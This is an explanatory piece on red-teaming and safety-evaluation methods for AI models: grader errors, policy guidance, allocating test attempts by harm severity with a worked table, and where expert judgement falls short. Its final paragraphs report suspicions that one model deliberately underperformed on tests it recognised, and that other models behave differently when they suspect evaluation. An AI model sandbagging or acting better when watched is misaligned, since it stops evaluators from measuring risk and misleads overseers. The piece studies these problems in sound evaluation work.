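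On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, to correct a "misconfiguration". The company doesn't attribute the mistake to the grader, but its dated change log is a good example of how to record grader corrections, because it lets readers see which values to stop using.

### Official guidance

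The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The definition covers harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse, but doesn't specify how much testing to do or what standard a grader must meet. The order also required NIST to develop guidelines for red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

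The NAAIMES guidance recommends that testers validate their graders, but it doesn't cover red-teaming. A developer could follow it for ordinary benchmarks and still use an unvalidated grader on jailbreaks, where *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that grader errors are worst. Ahmad and colleagues argue that red-teaming should be paired with externally set thresholds and with practices that hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Whoever sets such a threshold would also have to specify how to measure against it, because the same model can be above or below a 10% limit depending on the grader.

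### Severity against measured rates

The argument for allocating effort by severity is strongest when failures are rare. Suppose the grader is perfect and a model gives harmful help with harassment in 10% of attempts and with weapons in 0.1%. Dividing 1,000 attempts in proportion to these failure rates would assign about ten to weapons.

A tester who wants to estimate total harm can weight each category by how bad one failure would be. Neyman allocation then divides attempts in proportion to each category's weight times its standard deviation.

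| Harm of one weapons failure, with one harassment failure as 1 | Share of attempts for weapons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The severity weight, which experts set by judgement, affects the allocation more than anything the tester is likely to measure. If two experts' weights for weapons risks differ by a factor of ten, one may want to spend half of the budget on those risks while the other wants to spend nine tenths. Developers who allocate by severity should therefore publish their weights, or at least their order of priority, as OpenAI does for biological and chemical risks.

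Even with 91% of the attempts, the tester would have a 40% chance of seeing no weapons failure. This is a reason to give severe categories expert testers who know what a dangerous answer looks like, not just a larger share of routine prompts.

Expert judgement has also been wrong. The AI Security Institute wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its simulated network, and Engadget quotes the institute's chief executive as saying he expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". A programme that relied on that forecast would have put off preparing harder tests. Critics also find it hard to tell what would change the experts' minds. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its second biology threshold, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would count as crossing it.

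Measured rates can correct such judgements because anyone with the same prompts and grader can repeat the measurement. They also show declines that nobody predicted. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the model's resistance to jailbreaks decline.

But the measurements can disagree. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one set of OpenAI's biological tests, while the outside testers Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. The tests may instead have measured different skills, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

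Anthropic faces the same difficulty. Its 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low even with a perfect grader. The error could be largest in the most severe categories, where the prompts may look least like ordinary requests.
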